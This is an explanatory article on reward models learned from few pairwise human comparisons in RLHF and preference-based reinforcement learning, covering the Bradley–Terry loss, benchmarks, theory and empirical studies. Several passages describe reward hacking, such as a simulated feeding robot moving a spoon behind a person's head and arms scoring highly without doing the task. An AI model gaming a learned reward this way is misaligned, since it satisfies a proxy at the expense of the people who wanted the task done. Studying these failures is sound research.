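# Reward models learned from few pairwise human comparisons, and why they can fail to guide reinforcement learning

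## How pairwise comparisons become a reward model and then a policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a computer program toward a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. People say which of two examples of the program's behaviour is better. A second program, the reward model, learns from their answers to give any behaviour a numerical score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first program until its behaviour scores highly. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games. It became widely known through chat assistants such as ChatGPT, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Collecting human answers takes time and money, so the reward model often has to learn from very few of them, and much research concerns the problems this causes.

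### Policies, rewards and the case for comparing

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. One possible policy is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A trajectory is a full sequence of states and actions, such as a day of temperatures and heater settings, and a segment is a short part of a trajectory.

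The thermostat's reward takes one line to write, but a reward for scrambling an egg is harder to specify. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that it would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and that a rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people want. Even standard benchmarks have this problem. In *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a simulated two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. When it was trained with 200 human comparisons instead, it walked on both.

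People could instead score each clip out of ten, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They also tested the two approaches without people, by fitting one reward model to each clip's true total reward and another to comparisons generated from those totals. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. Neither approach was consistently better on Atari games.

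For language models, Lambert gives a related reason in *Preference Data*: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. But a comparison shows only that one answer was preferred to the other, and both may be wrong.

### From one answer to a loss

Suppose a person has watched segments A and B. The reward model gives each step of each segment a number $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$, and $\hat R$ is the sum over the segment. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952 and a close relative of chess ratings, turns the two sums into the probability that the person prefers A:

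$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(A) - \hat R(B))}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ equals one half when the sums are equal and approaches 1 or 0 as they move apart. Training looks for the reward model that makes the collected answers most probable, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \big[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\big]$$

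Here $(\mu_A, \mu_B)$ is (1, 0) if the person chose A, (0, 1) if B, and (½, ½) for a tie. Christiano and colleagues discard pairs that the person cannot compare.

For example, if the model gives the three steps of A rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the three steps of B rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the sums are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the person prefers A is $\sigma(1.0) \approx 0.73$. The loss is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ if the person chooses A and $-\ln 0.27 \approx 1.31$ if the person chooses B. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is about −0.27 for A and +0.73 for B, so it is nearly three times as steep when the choice contradicts the model's prediction. If the person chose A and the update widens the difference to 1.5, the predicted probability rises to 0.82 and the loss falls to 0.20.

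The formula treats a person as adding up reward across the clip, counting every moment equally, whereas in some later work, people are assumed to judge regret, which is how far a clip falls short of optimal behaviour. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is much better than the other. Christiano and colleagues did not believe this, so they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then becomes $0.9\,\sigma + 0.05$, which stays between 0.05 and 0.95, so a single mistaken answer can add no more than about 3 to the loss.

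### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues' training loop starts with an untrained policy that moves more or less at random. People compare one- to two-second clips of its movements, and their answers are used to train a first, crude reward model. After that, three processes run in parallel.

1. The policy acts in the simulator and collects trajectories. The reward model supplies the reward at each step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy against it.
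2. The system cuts new pairs of segments from those trajectories and sends some of them to a person. To choose them, it keeps three reward models, each fitted to a different resample of the labels, draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, and shows the pairs on which the three models disagree most. (In some tasks this did worse than choosing at random.)
3. The reward models train again on all the answers so far, and the policy carries on with the new version.

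Requests for human comparisons are frequent at the start of training, and their rate then falls in inverse proportion to the time elapsed. They continue throughout training because the policy keeps reaching behaviour that no earlier comparison covered, and a policy trained against a frozen reward model can learn behaviour far from what people want.

The people in most of these experiments were contractors who had read a task description of a sentence or two. They took three to five seconds over an average pair. Christiano and colleagues put the total human effort at between fifteen minutes and five hours, though their account of the experiments gives thirty minutes as the lower end. With 700 human labels the method came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. (The true reward is the one the person has in mind. In a simulation it is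 a known function that the experimenter hides from the agent.)

Results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human labels, the agent did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the driving game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour with no obvious reward function, from 900 comparisons that took the researchers less than an hour. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between tasks deserve little weight.

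### Simulated teachers and the usual baseline

Most experiments use a simulated teacher, a program that labels pairs from the hidden true reward, because recruiting people to test every variant of an algorithm is impractical and, with real people, there is no true reward to measure the result against. In its simplest form, the simulated teacher always picks the segment with the higher total reward. In the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. The exception was a four-legged robot, for which human labels worked clearly better, apparently because people were told to favour clips in which it stood upright.

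Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) considered a perfect teacher unrealistic and built the *B-Pref* benchmark around imperfect ones. It has six teachers and four tasks. Two of the tasks involve walking, and in the other two a simulated robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole.

| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the segment with the higher true sum |
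| Stoc | Picks at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities |
| Mistake | Labels as Oracle does, then flips 10% of the answers |
| Skip | Gives no answer when both segments score low |
| Equal | Declares a tie when the two sums are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the step after it |

If the sums in the worked example were true rewards, Oracle would pick A every time, Mistake 90% of the time and Stoc 73% of the time. In a clip of 50 steps, the length B-Pref uses for walking, Myopic gives the first step less than 1% of the weight of the last. The thresholds for Skip and Equal change with the policy, because each is a tenth of the total reward the current policy gets on average over a stretch of the same length.

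For walking, B-Pref reports a normalised return, which is the trained policy's true return divided by that of a policy trained directly on the true reward. For the robot arm, it reports the success rate. The two algorithms Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often poorly with Mistake and Stoc, which give wrong answers. On the harder walking task, Skip and Equal even beat Oracle, perhaps because choosing firmly between two nearly identical clips overstates the difference between them.

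These teachers remain a rough substitute for people because each has only one flaw at a time, while a person might have several. The benchmark also includes only tasks where the true reward varies from step to step and the agent reads the state directly instead of through a camera, so a good score is weak evidence about tasks without these features.

One of the two algorithms was PEBBLE, which has become the common baseline for new methods. (The other was an updated version of the 2017 loop.) PEBBLE changes that loop in two main ways. Before anyone answers a question, the agent spends a while exploring, with an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited:

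$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{k}$ is the k-th nearest state in its memory. The first clips then show varied behaviour that a person can judge, in place of random twitching. PEBBLE also reuses old experience. The 2017 loop trained the policy only on fresh trajectories, since the rewards attached to older ones came from an outdated reward model. PEBBLE stores everything and recomputes all the stored rewards each time the reward model changes.

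With 1,400 labels from a perfect simulated teacher, Lee and colleagues matched the performance of reinforcement learning on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. With the same number of labels, their version of the older method did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. They also labelled some behaviours themselves, and taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons. The 2017 figure for a series of backflips was 900. The set-ups differ in more than the algorithm, so the ratio is only suggestive, but it shows how much label counts for similar behaviour can vary.

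### The language-model version

The terms "preference-based reinforcement learning" and "RLHF" overlap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) treats RLHF as the broader term, covering corrections, ratings and other feedback as well as comparisons, but notes that many authors use the two interchangeably.

In a language model the policy is the model itself. The starting state is a prompt $x$, and the whole response $y$ counts as a single action. The reward model is usually another language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for the full response, so there is no sum over steps:

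$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

The loss is the same as before. Lambert lists other differences from classical control. The response does not determine the next prompt, so an episode is typically one step long. The policy starts from a capable pretrained model, and training normally includes a penalty for drifting away from it. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022. OpenAI first trained a model on example answers, then fitted a reward model to comparisons of responses to about 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. It finished the reward model before starting reinforcement learning, whereas Christiano and colleagues interleaved labelling with training. Many developers have since repeated the InstructGPT cycle several times.

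By late 2026, developers train models with both comparisons and rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, shows an estimate that training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, grew from 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. That figure covers all kinds of reward, but Lambert places most of the recent innovation in checkable ones. Comparisons still matter where no automatic check exists, as with tone, style and general helpfulness. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, trained it at length on checkable problems, then added reward models of general preferences in a final stage. Many comparisons now come from other AI models rather than people. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not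 public.

### Sparse data, sparse reward and typical budgets

Sparse data means few comparisons relative to the behaviours the policy can reach. Sparse reward means a reward that is zero almost everywhere, such as 1 at the moment a door opens and 0 at every other moment. Either can occur without the other. A programmer can easily check a million times whether the door is open, so the data are plentiful, but the reward is sparse and the agent has difficulty opening the door for the first time. In contrast, a reward model fitted to 50 comparisons gives a number at every step, but little evidence supports most of those numbers.

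If the true reward is nearly always zero, two random clips will often both contain no reward, and the correct judgment is a tie. Christiano and colleagues found that ties were common in some Atari games, but never a large majority.

| Setting | Comparisons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots, human labels | 700 | Christiano and colleagues |
| Atari games, human labels | 5,500 | Christiano and colleagues |
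| New behaviours, researchers' own labels | 800–1,300 | Christiano and colleagues |
| New behaviours with PEBBLE, researchers' own labels | 50–200 | Lee and colleagues |
| Locomotion with PEBBLE, simulated teacher | 400–1,400 | Lee and colleagues |
| Walking in B-Pref, simulated teachers | 500–2,000 | Lee and colleagues |
| Robot arm in B-Pref, simulated teachers | 10,000–20,000 | Lee and colleagues |
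| InstructGPT | about 33,000 prompts | Lambert |
| Tülu 3, an openly documented language model | about 1 million pairs | Lambert |

Using a simulated teacher can obscure how much human time the robot-arm budgets would require. At three to five seconds per answer, 20,000 comparisons for a single task would take one person 17 to 28 hours without a break.

Opinions differ on how much the cost of labeling matters. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns. That conclusion holds for short clips that anyone can judge. For language models, Lambert describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as a small one, and still calls the resulting data sparse for the range of preferences it has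 to represent.

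## What a small set of comparisons leaves undetermined

Fitting a reward model means finding scores that explain the comparisons. When there are few comparisons, many very different sets of scores explain them equally well. Which set the model learns then depends on details such as the network's design and random initialization, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximize those scores.

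### Constants, sums and missing links

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* In a language model, the constant can differ between prompts if people only compare responses to the same prompt. This is usually harmless, because the policy does not choose its prompts. Adding a constant to the reward of every step is also harmless in control tasks where every episode has the same length. But if an episode can end early, adding 1 to the reward of every step raises the total reward of long episodes relative to short ones, and comparisons between clips of equal length give no evidence about whether it should.

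The labels also don't determine how the reward is divided among the steps of a clip. In a three-step clip, rewards of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6 have the same sum as rewards of 2, 0 and 0, so both assignments fit any comparison of that clip equally well. Only comparisons involving other clips that contain some of the same steps can distinguish between them.

A more serious problem arises when no chain of comparisons links two groups of behaviours. Suppose a person sees four behaviours and gives two labels, A≻B and C≻D. Here are two reward models that fit these labels:

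| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score of A | 4 | 10 |
| Score of B | 0 | 6 |
| Score of C | 10 | 4 |
| Score of D | 6 | 0 |
| Loss per label | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Behaviour the policy learns | C | A |

Both models give the winner of each pair a reward 4 higher than the loser's. The predicted probability of each label is therefore $\sigma(4) \approx 0.982$, and the loss per pair is $-\ln 0.982 \approx 0.018$. If A and B are two ways of walking and C and D are two ways of falling over, a robot trained with Model 1 learns to fall over, even though both models have the same loss.

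Comparing A with C would distinguish the two models, since Model 1 gives A a 0.25% chance of winning and Model 2 gives it 99.75%. Comparing A with D could be less useful. If the person chose A, the answer would connect the two groups, but either A or C could still be the best of the four. A single answer also doesn't show how much better the chosen behaviour is.

### Why the scores inflate

The gap of 4 in this example is arbitrary. The loss on a label is $\ln(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's lead. It is 0.018 for a lead of 4, about 0.0003 for a lead of 8, and about 0.0000001 for a lead of 16. If a reward model gets every label right, doubling all its scores lowers the loss, so no best-fitting model exists and the scores keep growing as long as training continues. The 10% error rate that Christiano and colleagues built into their formula does not prevent this, because the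 loss levels off near 0.05 but still falls with every increase in the lead.

Conflicting labels do stop the growth. If a person compares A with B ten times and picks A nine times, the loss is lowest when A's reward is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ higher than B's. Small datasets seldom contain such conflicts, because people usually see each pair once.

Developers can stop training early or add a penalty on large scores (regularisation), but then the penalty determines the size of the gap, so the gap doesn't measure how strongly the person preferred A. For a single label, a penalty of $0.01\,\Delta^2$ gives a gap of about 2.8, and a penalty of $0.001\,\Delta^2$ gives about 4.7.

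### How many comparisons are enough

Linking N behaviours into one connected set takes at least N − 1 comparisons, and estimating their scores takes more. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a lower bound of order N log N for randomly chosen pairs. Public chatbot rankings easily meet this bound. One used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 models, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, however, each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. A dataset of 10,000 responses then consists of 5,000 separate pairs, with no comparisons linking one pair to another.

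Reward models can still learn from few comparisons because behaviours share features. Suppose the reward depended only on the height of the robot's head, and the heights in A, B, C and D were 1.0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 metres. We could then infer from either label that higher is better, and so rank all four behaviours. More generally, if the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, the unknowns are $d$ weights instead of $N$ scores, and every comparison helps to estimate them.

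Language models supply such features in the form of embeddings, lists of numbers that describe a response. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained on embeddings eventually learns the right preference probabilities. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their bound on the error after $n$ comparisons shrinks as

$$n^{-s/(s+d)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the embedding and $s$ is larger for smoother reward functions. With $s = 2$ and $d = 10$, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. With $d = 100$ it takes $2^{51}$ times as many, and real embeddings often have thousands of entries. So the theorem shows that the approach is sound in the limit, but it can't explain why reward models do reasonably well on realistic budgets. Presumably the rewards people have in mind are much simpler than the worst case it allows for.

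The choice of pairs also matters. In the same analysis, the error in an estimated reward gap is multiplied by $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is roughly the probability of the choice. This factor is 4 when both options are equally likely to be chosen and about 57 when their rewards differ by 4. If a person always picks A over B, the gap could be 5 or 50. Pairs of similar quality therefore give the most precise measurements.

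Pukdee and colleagues capture the problem of missing links in a single quantity, the connectivity of the data. For two candidate reward models $f$ and $g$, let $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ be the gaps they assign to a pair. Then

$$\lambda = \min_{f,g} \frac{\text{average of } (\Delta f - \Delta g)^2 \text{ over the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f - g \text{ over the responses that matter}}$$

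Connectivity is low when two candidate reward models nearly agree on the pairs people compared but disagree on other pairs. Models 1 and 2 above assign the same gap to each compared pair, so the numerator is 0. One model scores A and B 6 points higher than the other does, and C and D 6 points lower, so the variance is 36 and $\lambda$ is 0.

If each behaviour's score can vary independently, $\lambda$ reduces to the Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. This value is 0.59 for three comparisons in a chain (A–B, B–C and C–D) and 1 for three that all include A (A–B, A–C and A–D). If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\lambda$ is zero whenever some feature has the same value for both behaviours in every compared pair.

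Pukdee and colleagues then bound the share of new pairs that the fitted model ranks correctly. For any threshold $k$,

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; P(\text{true gap} \ge k) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2 \lambda}$$

where $D$ is a constant and $C$ measures the flexibility of the class of reward models, typically falling as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Doubling the connectivity therefore improves the bound as much as collecting four times as many labels. A more flexible class of models does harm in two ways. It raises $C$, and it can lower $\lambda$, because it contains more pairs of candidates that the comparisons fail to separate. The bound assumes that the class contains the true reward and that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. When they don't, the fit approaches the nearest Bradley–Terry approximation, and more labels do not remove the remaining error.

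Wide gaps help here, although Sun and colleagues favour close pairs. The two results are compatible because a close pair gives more information about the size of a gap, while a wide gap allows more error before the ranking flips.

To test the idea on real data, Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, and used another reward model to label the pairs.

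| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst, probably because they concentrate on safety. But there were only four datasets, the least connected one slightly beat the next, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on its own kind of data. In the synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but accuracy was not always good when connectivity was high.

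### Can comparisons replace rewards?

Theorists disagree about whether unlimited human comparisons would be as good as rewards, because they make different assumptions about the answers people give.

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, conclude that standard reinforcement learning algorithms can largely be used with human comparisons. Their method places an interface between the algorithm and the person, which keeps the set of all reward functions consistent with the person's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface checks whether these functions all give roughly the same difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory. If they do, the interface returns that difference without asking the person. Otherwise, the person compares the two trajectories many times, and the interface converts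 the share of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a trajectory that wins 73% of the time has a reward 1 higher than the reference.

With this interface, the algorithm needs no more experience of its environment than it would with true rewards. The number of questions grows as

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d_R$ measures the complexity of the class of reward functions, $g$ is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. Importantly, the count does not grow with the amount of experience the algorithm collects.

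It can still be enormous. With the logistic function, $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26 if reward gaps never exceed 1, about 3,200 if they reach 4, and nearly 500 million if they reach 10. The proof also requires that the true reward belong to a known class, that the function linking gaps to probabilities be known, and that its slope never fall to zero.

Wang and colleagues show why the last two conditions matter. Suppose people always prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 and outcome 2 to outcome 3, and never make mistakes. One action leads to outcome 1 or outcome 3 with equal probability, and another always leads to outcome 2. If the rewards for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5, 0 and −1, the first action earns −0.25 on average, so the second, which earns 0, is better. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −0.5, the first action earns 0.25 on average and is better. Both sets of rewards predict every answer correctly,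 so no number of comparisons between outcomes can show which action is better.

Noisy answers don't help if nobody knows how the noise relates to the reward. In another example, outcome 1 beats outcome 2 70% of the time, outcome 2 beats outcome 3 80% of the time, and outcome 1 beats outcome 3 90.3% of the time. The logistic function explains these figures with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39, and a different function explains them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3 is slightly worse than outcome 2 under the logistic function and slightly better under the other. (The published proof has the two percentages the other way round, which would make the gamble worse in both cases.)

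Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They describe a language model as a set of strategies plus a rule that assigns questions to strategies. Because the model cannot tell all questions apart, it must sometimes use one strategy for a whole group. Here is a version of their example with three questions, three strategies and numbers filled in:

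| Usefulness | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Question 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 2.3 |

If the model must use a single strategy, C is the best choice, although it never ranks first on any question. Standard RLHF in effect awards points for rank, which gives A four points, C three and B two, so it picks A. A better algorithm can't fix this, because people would rank the strategies the same way if C were worth only 0.1 on each question, and then A would be best.

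Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is a goal for which the trained model falls short of the best achievable result by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons collected during training.

They also found that one kind of noise in people's choices does not help. Suppose the probability of choosing a response is its usefulness divided by the total usefulness of the two. Responses worth 0.9 and 0.3 then produce a 75% choice, and so do responses worth 0.09 and 0.03. We can infer from the answers the ratio between two responses to the same question, but not how much is at stake on that question compared with others. Wang and colleagues' proof requires the probability to depend in a known way on the difference between two rewards measured on a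 common scale, and this noise violates that condition. Comparisons can replace rewards when the condition holds, because the frequency of people's "mistakes" then shows how much they care, but otherwise they provide little more than a ranking.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. This is true if the policy can pick the best response to each prompt separately, but not if outcomes depend on chance or if improving the response to one prompt makes the response to another worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a similar impossibility proof based on such trade-offs. In a training run described there, the fit to some of 100 held-out comparisons steadily worsened, which suggests that training makes these trade-offs whether or not the data contain the information needed to make them.

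Sparse data bring practice closer to the pessimistic case. If people label each pair only once, the data do not show how often they would have chosen differently, and the reward model can estimate this only by pooling pairs with similar features. How well human errors track the strength of a preference is a separate question, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that such noise is informative for reasoning tasks. When they used Gemini 2.0 Pro in place of a human labeller on 50 questions, it usually chose a direct correct answer over a correct answer that included backtracking, even though backtracking is useful on hard problems. They suggest collecting a few ratings as well. In theory, the shortfall stays within a constant factor even if the number of ratings grows only with the squared logarithm of the number of strategies.

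### Irrelevant features that explain the labels

Features shared across clips let a reward model generalise beyond the pairs people compared, but a few labels may not determine which features matter. Suppose a robot's sensors report 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no facts, each of which favours one clip or the other at random. The chance that a given fact agrees with all of 10 labels is 1 in 1,024, so on average about one of them will predict every label perfectly. With 20 labels, this is unlikely. But if an irrelevant feature goes along with success in the behaviours people compared, collecting more labels on those behaviours won't rule it out.

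Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They call a reward misidentified if it predicts held-out comparisons well but produces a bad policy. Their simulated tasks included moving a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. They generated behaviour by adding varying amounts of randomness to an expert policy, and a simulated teacher labelled every possible pair. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons, followed by the success rate of the policy trained on it, averaged over three runs.

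| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 94%, 4% | 96%, 5% | 97%, 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 89%, 6% | 96%, 44% | 98%, 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 87%, 0% | 92%, 0.3% | 93%, 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the bad policies above the good ones, so poor training of the policy does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the spoons in the data approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give higher reward for a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which on this data is almost the same as being close. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, fast rotation happened to go with slightly higher reward, and the arm learned to fold up and spin.

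The label counts also overstate how varied the data is. The 52,326 comparisons are all the possible pairs among 324 trajectories, and the 780 are all the pairs among 40. Labelling every pair makes the ranking of those trajectories very reliable, but it adds no examples of other behaviour, such as a spoon approaching from behind.

More data did help on HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal runs. The reward learned from 780 comparisons was misidentified, while the one learned from 52,326 correctly gave the expert the higher score. The true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input. Itch scratching is at the other extreme, since success depends on a combination of position, movement and force. Performance improved sharply only when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched.

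Missing inputs can be as harmful to a reward model as irrelevant ones. When the reward model for the feeding task could not observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward, also without observing the food, succeeded 99% of the time.

One way to deal with irrelevant inputs is to remove them. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues did this by hand, and performance rose almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs removed. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, automate this with a method called R2N ("robust to noise"). R2N first deletes a random 80% of the connections between the reward model's inputs and its first layer. Then, after every 100 training updates, it removes the weakest fifth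 of the remaining connections and adds the same number where they would reduce the loss fastest, so connections gradually collect on the useful inputs. R2N applies a similar procedure to the networks that train the policy.

Muslimani and colleagues tested R2N on simulated robots with extra inputs made of random numbers, which raised the number of inputs in the running task from 17 to 171. They combined R2N with PEBBLE and two of its successors, SURF and RUNE, on five tasks with budgets of 400 to 10,000 comparisons. R2N improved the final result in all 15 combinations of method and task, and the improvement was at least 50% in almost half of them. In the running task, it beat plain PEBBLE at every budget from 100 to 10,000 comparisons. Pruning only the reward model did significantly worse than pruning the policy's networks too, so the gain does not come from a better reward alone.

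A simulated teacher provided all the labels, and the added inputs were unrelated to the task. Even in a harder test, where these inputs imitated the distributions of real ones, each was drawn independently of what the robot was doing. R2N was therefore tested only on inputs that match the labels by coincidence. These experiments don't show that it would help the feeding robot, which was misled by an input it needed for the task, the distance to the mouth.

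Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, address features that do correlate with success. In some of their small grid worlds, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water predicts success, and a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. Chen and colleagues choose the trajectories expected to be most informative about the reward and sort them into a single ranking. Placing a new trajectory in a ranking of 100 takes about seven comparisons and implies how it ranks against all the others, so no group of trajectories is left unconnected to the rest.

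On a task with lava to avoid, their method earned an average return of 17.7 over five runs, compared with 8.7 for standard training, mainly because fewer runs settled on the wrong goal. It had the highest average on five of the six tasks, though the statistical evidence is modest. Every method did badly on the sixth. The chain also relies on accurate answers, since one mistake can misrank a trajectory relative to many others.

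## How assumptions about human choice distort the learned reward

Collecting more comparisons helps only if people choose roughly the way the loss assumes. The standard loss adds up the rewards of the steps in each clip, assumes people compare the two sums, and treats wrong answers as random slips by people who all want the same thing. When people choose differently, training still finds the rewards that best fit their answers, but those rewards can describe a different task from the one people wanted done.

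### Dividing one label among many steps

Suppose a robot arm is supposed to close a box. In clip A the lid shuts, in clip B the arm hovers above it, and a person prefers A. Here are three ways to reward the steps of A:

| | Reach | Touch lid | Push | Lid shuts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

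If the steps of B add up to 0, all three models give the person's choice a probability of 0.88 and have a loss of 0.13. But a policy trained with Model 3 can earn a high reward by repeatedly reaching for the box without closing it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and some methods, such as *PAWS* (2026), avoid scoring single steps because of it.

The standard loss favours something like Model 1. The loss depends only on the sum of the rewards in each clip, so one label raises the rewards for reaching, touching, pushing and shutting by the same amount.

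*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly flat rewards of this kind in simulated robot-arm tasks. When the arm had to unplug a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but the standard reward model scored most steps at around 0.4 to 0.5. It seems more likely that this happens because the loss pushes the reward of every step in a clip equally. Gao and colleagues instead attribute it to the loss no longer separating two clips once the preferred one is ahead, but the loss keeps separating them, only more weakly, which is why scores inflate.

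Their method, Search-Based Preference Weighting, uses demonstrations of the task to decide which steps deserve credit. For each step of a labelled clip, it finds the most similar state and action in the demonstrations and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. It then converts the distances into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}}$$

The Bradley–Terry formula compares the weighted sums $\sum_t w_t\,\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ instead of the unweighted ones. With $\tau = 0.7$, the value that worked best, distances of 2.1, 1.4 and 0 give weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84, so most of the update goes to the third step. A very large $\tau$ makes all the weights equal, as in the standard model.

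Gao and colleagues tested the method on eight robot-arm tasks with a single demonstration, training each policy from a fixed dataset. The table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks. LiRE, a rival method, learns from ranked lists of clips. D-REX also uses the demonstration, adding artificial comparisons between it and ordinary clips.

| Method | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|
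| Standard reward model | 45% | 42% |
| D-REX | 47% | 45% |
| LiRE | 54% | 56% |
| Search-Based Preference Weighting | 62% | 69% |

Imitating the demonstration without any comparisons did much worse. With 200 labels from real people, the weighted method closed the box 56% of the time, compared with 2% for D-REX, and swept an object into a hole 70% of the time, compared with 40%. Results varied widely between runs, and LiRE was still better at pulling a handle.

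The weights measure how closely behavior resembles the demonstration, which is not quite the same as how much it matters. If the arm reaches for the box normally in both clips but then knocks it over in one, the reaching gets most of the weight and the mistake gets little.

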